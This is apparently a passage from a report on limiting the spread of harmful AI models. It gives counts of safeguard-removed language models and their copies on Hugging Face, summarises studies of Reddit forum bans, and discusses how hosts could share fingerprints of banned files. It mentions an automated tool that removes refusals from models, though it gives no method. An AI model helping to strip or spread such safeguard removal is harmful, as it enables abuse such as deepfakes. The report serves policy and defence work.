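Deleting adapters of celebrities also can't protect most of the people in the board's deepfakes. Cui and colleagues found that about 56% of the images and videos showed people who were not celebrities. Newer tools can undress or animate someone from one photograph, without an adapter of that person.

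### Copies of safeguard-removed language models

Redistributors often copy language models with their safeguards removed before any host tries to delete them. The AI security company 10a Labs measured this in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). It searched Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" in English, Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. It found 17,727 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026 and sorted them with GPT-5.

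GPT-5 linked 12,360 of the repositories to the removal of safeguards. These were 3,471 original safeguard-removed models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 harmful datasets. Each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, but one maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged fewer than two.

Copies are mostly uploaded by people other than the original model's maker. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that made originals and at least 1,011 that redistributed them, and only 24% of the makers also redistributed. So a maker who agrees to take a model down usually has no control over the copies. The table uses the company's counts to show what would have remained on Hugging Face after different removals.

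| What Hugging Face removes | Originals and compressed copies left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11,635 |
| Every original | 8,164 (70%) |
| All copies from the three largest redistributors | 7,430 (64%) |
| Every original and those three accounts' copies | 3,959 (34%) |

10a Labs concludes that removing originals doesn't meaningfully reduce availability. This is right about the number of files, but it may underestimate the effect on downloads. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) examined 8,608 repositories of language models modified to weaken their safeguards. More than half used a format designed for home computers, yet the most downloaded versions had little or no compression. Deleting those versions could inconvenience many users, at least until they switched to a compressed copy. However, downloads are only a rough guide to use because, as Sokhansanj points out, one person may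 download the same model repeatedly.

Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Dealing with three redistributors is much easier than dealing with a thousand makers, but closing their accounts could also remove many unrelated models. One of the three had published more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of them were copies of models with their safeguards removed. It would make more sense to ask that account's owner to stop converting such models, and to close the account only if the owner refused.

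Another of the three accounts, with 936 of the copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says these copies still exist elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many it found. A second count would have helped test whether other redistributors replaced the lost copies.

Removing a model completely gets harder as the number of copies grows. Suppose a host has an independent 90% chance of finding the original and each copy. It would find all of them 73% of the time if there were two copies (0.9³), but only 35% of the time if there were nine (0.9¹⁰). Even if the host removes them all, someone can often make a replacement. After an automated tool for removing refusals came out in late 2025, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

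Ease of installation also seems to matter. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that used or recommended models with their safeguards removed. Of these, 43% mentioned one service that lets developers add a compressed model with a single command, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of new projects began to rise faster in mid-2025, months before the automated tool expanded the supply of models. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that fewer developers would use a model if such a service dropped it, even if the file remained available elsewhere.

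All of 10a Labs' counts are approximate, because nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand. The company also counted repositories rather than distinct models, and its count of copies covers only Hugging Face.

### What happened when Reddit closed forums

Nobody seems to have measured total use of a type of model before and after a host banned it. The closest good evidence comes from Reddit, which closed several forums for harassment in 2015. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) studied two of them: r/fatpeoplehate, where people mocked fat strangers, and a forum devoted to racism.

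The researchers matched each regular member of the closed forums with a Reddit user who posted in related forums that stayed open. The matched users had accounts of about the same age, with similar numbers of posts and scores from other users. After the closures, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matches. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%.

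Among members who stayed on Reddit, the use of hateful words fell by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for the racist forum, relative to their matches. Those figures are based on a short list of words that the researchers had checked by hand. With a longer, automatically generated list, the falls were 82% and 59%. Hateful language did not change significantly in the other forums that these members moved into. Both lists came from the closed forums' own vocabulary, so they would miss new slurs. Chandrasekharan and colleagues also acknowledge that the ban may have moved the behaviour to other websites.

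After Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, its members quickly set up replacement forums, and *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018) found that other users and moderators acted together to contain them. The study recommends combining bans with strong moderation elsewhere. Hugging Face did much less when users uploaded models that Civitai had removed, and left some online even after journalists reported them.

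*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two communities that left Reddit for their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017, and in February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting. The researchers fitted trend lines to activity in the 120 days before and after each measure, then estimated the sudden change between the two lines. They left out the 15 days on either side of each measure, when activity was erratic.

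After r/The_Donald and r/Incels moved off Reddit, their daily posts fell by 55% and 73%, respectively. Both communities also attracted fewer newcomers. The members who moved posted more than the average member had on Reddit, but they had already been unusually active. Those whose usernames the researchers could match across the two sites typically posted less after the move.

The_Donald shrank after it moved, but the share of posts that a computer program rated as highly toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, a 42% increase, among posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats. The researchers found no significant change in toxicity for r/Incels. The study had no comparison group, so other events may have affected the results. Leaders of both communities had also considered a move in advance, and a less organised group might have lost more members.

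### Why files may behave differently from conversations

A forum depends on people turning up every day, so a 73% fall in posts after a move to a new site badly weakens it. A model doesn't need a community to keep working. One person can store a copy for years and then upload it again, and it will be exactly as capable as before. Even if 73% of the copies were deleted, the model would still be available to anyone who found one of the rest.

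The community around the files is more vulnerable than the files themselves. Medeiros and colleagues identified 71 named 4chan users who began by talking or asking questions and later posted sexual images of their own. Of these, 40 had previously interacted with people who shared guides and answered technical questions. This doesn't prove that the help led them to post, and because more than 95% of posts were anonymous, the researchers could follow only a small minority of users. But if beginners need help, breaking up the places where they get it could reduce misuse even if every file remained available.

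An adapter works only with the model it was trained for or a closely related one, so someone has to train a new adapter when users move to a better image model. If a ban discourages people from making new adapters, archives of existing ones gradually become less useful. Language models with their safeguards removed also become outdated, but a modifier can quickly replace them by removing the refusals from a newer model.

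*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that developers are responsible for creating harmful models, but that distribution platforms are mainly responsible for how accessible those models are. On this view, a host can prevent some harm by removing a model even if copies remain elsewhere. Like other kinds of friction, removal helps most where casual users cause much of the harm.

### How hosts could work together

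Ostrom's eighth principle, nested layers, suggests a way for hosts to cooperate. In one of her examples, nine irrigation communities in the northern Philippines shared a dam made of brush and other local materials. The river regularly destroyed it, and the communities rebuilt it together, but each managed the water in its own canals. Model hosts could similarly keep their own rules while helping each other recognise files that one of them has removed. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share fingerprints of banned models, trace copies and notify each other of removals.

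A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a code usually written as 64 characters. Identical files always have the same code, and in practice different files never do. A host can therefore send another host the codes of harmful files instead of the files themselves, and the second host can look for matches without running any models.

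Sharing a list of SHA-256 codes would probably have worked well against the first copies of Civitai's models. Civitai identified its files by these codes, and according to 404 Media, people could search the archivists' own index by code. Hugging Face also records SHA-256 codes for large files, so it could have used a list from Civitai to find every exact copy, even those called "Test model".

However, changing a single number in a file changes about half the bits of its SHA-256 code, so the new code is no more similar to the old one than an unrelated file's code would be. Compressing a model also changes its code, so a list of the 3,471 original models' codes would not match any of the 8,164 compressed copies.

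Hosts could catch slightly altered copies by comparing the weights. Derivatives of the same parent are very similar, so a host should compare only the changes from the parent, Δ in the earlier notation. If someone added random noise a tenth as large as Δ, the altered copy would still score about 0.995 on a scale where identical changes score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. This method takes more computing than a SHA-256 check, and it can't detect a new, independently trained adapter of the same actress.

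When a host removes a model, it could use a family tree like those of Laufer and colleagues to find the model's copies and derivatives, including compressed ones, and review them too. It shouldn't delete them all automatically, because a later modifier may have fixed the problem. But people who want to hide a copy of a banned model won't name its parent. Wang and colleagues found that 80% of the Hugging Face repositories that stored files for the archive had an empty or missing description.

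Shared lists would also spread mistakes. Civitai bans all models of real people, but Hugging Face does not. The models that moved to Hugging Face included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might use for satire. A host that copied every removal would adopt the strictest or most political rule of any member. The list should therefore include the reason for each removal and any successful appeals, and each host should decide under its own rules.

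Hosts already cooperate in this way on images. StopNCII, a service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets people fingerprint their intimate pictures on their own devices. Participating companies, including Meta and TikTok, then look for matches on their sites. The fingerprints still match after small changes to a picture, but they don't identify the models that make such pictures.

The best-known joint commitment that covers models concerns child abuse. Thorn, a US non-profit that fights the sexual exploitation of children, published it in April 2024 with another non-profit, All Tech Is Human. Signatories promise to keep child abuse material out of their training data, assess models for this risk before releasing or hosting them, and stop their services from spreading tools made to produce such material. Hugging Face was not among the ten companies that joined at the launch: Amazon, Anthropic,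 Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI.

The principles are voluntary, and the companies largely report on themselves. Civitai's figure of 400 blocked uploads, for example, doesn't show how many it missed. Wang and colleagues classed 1,105 of the entries they found across the eight sites as advertising sexual content involving minors. They used a language model to classify the descriptions and don't give a count for each site, so the figure can't show whether Civitai kept its promise. It does suggest that commitments by some hosts have not removed such models from the wider network.

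An archive that publishes no content policy is unlikely to join any of these schemes, but it may depend on hosts that would. Wang and colleagues found that 2,099 of the archive's entries linked to files on Hugging Face, uploaded by just 424 accounts. Hugging Face could delete those files without the archive's agreement, and the links would stop working until someone uploaded the files to a less careful host.
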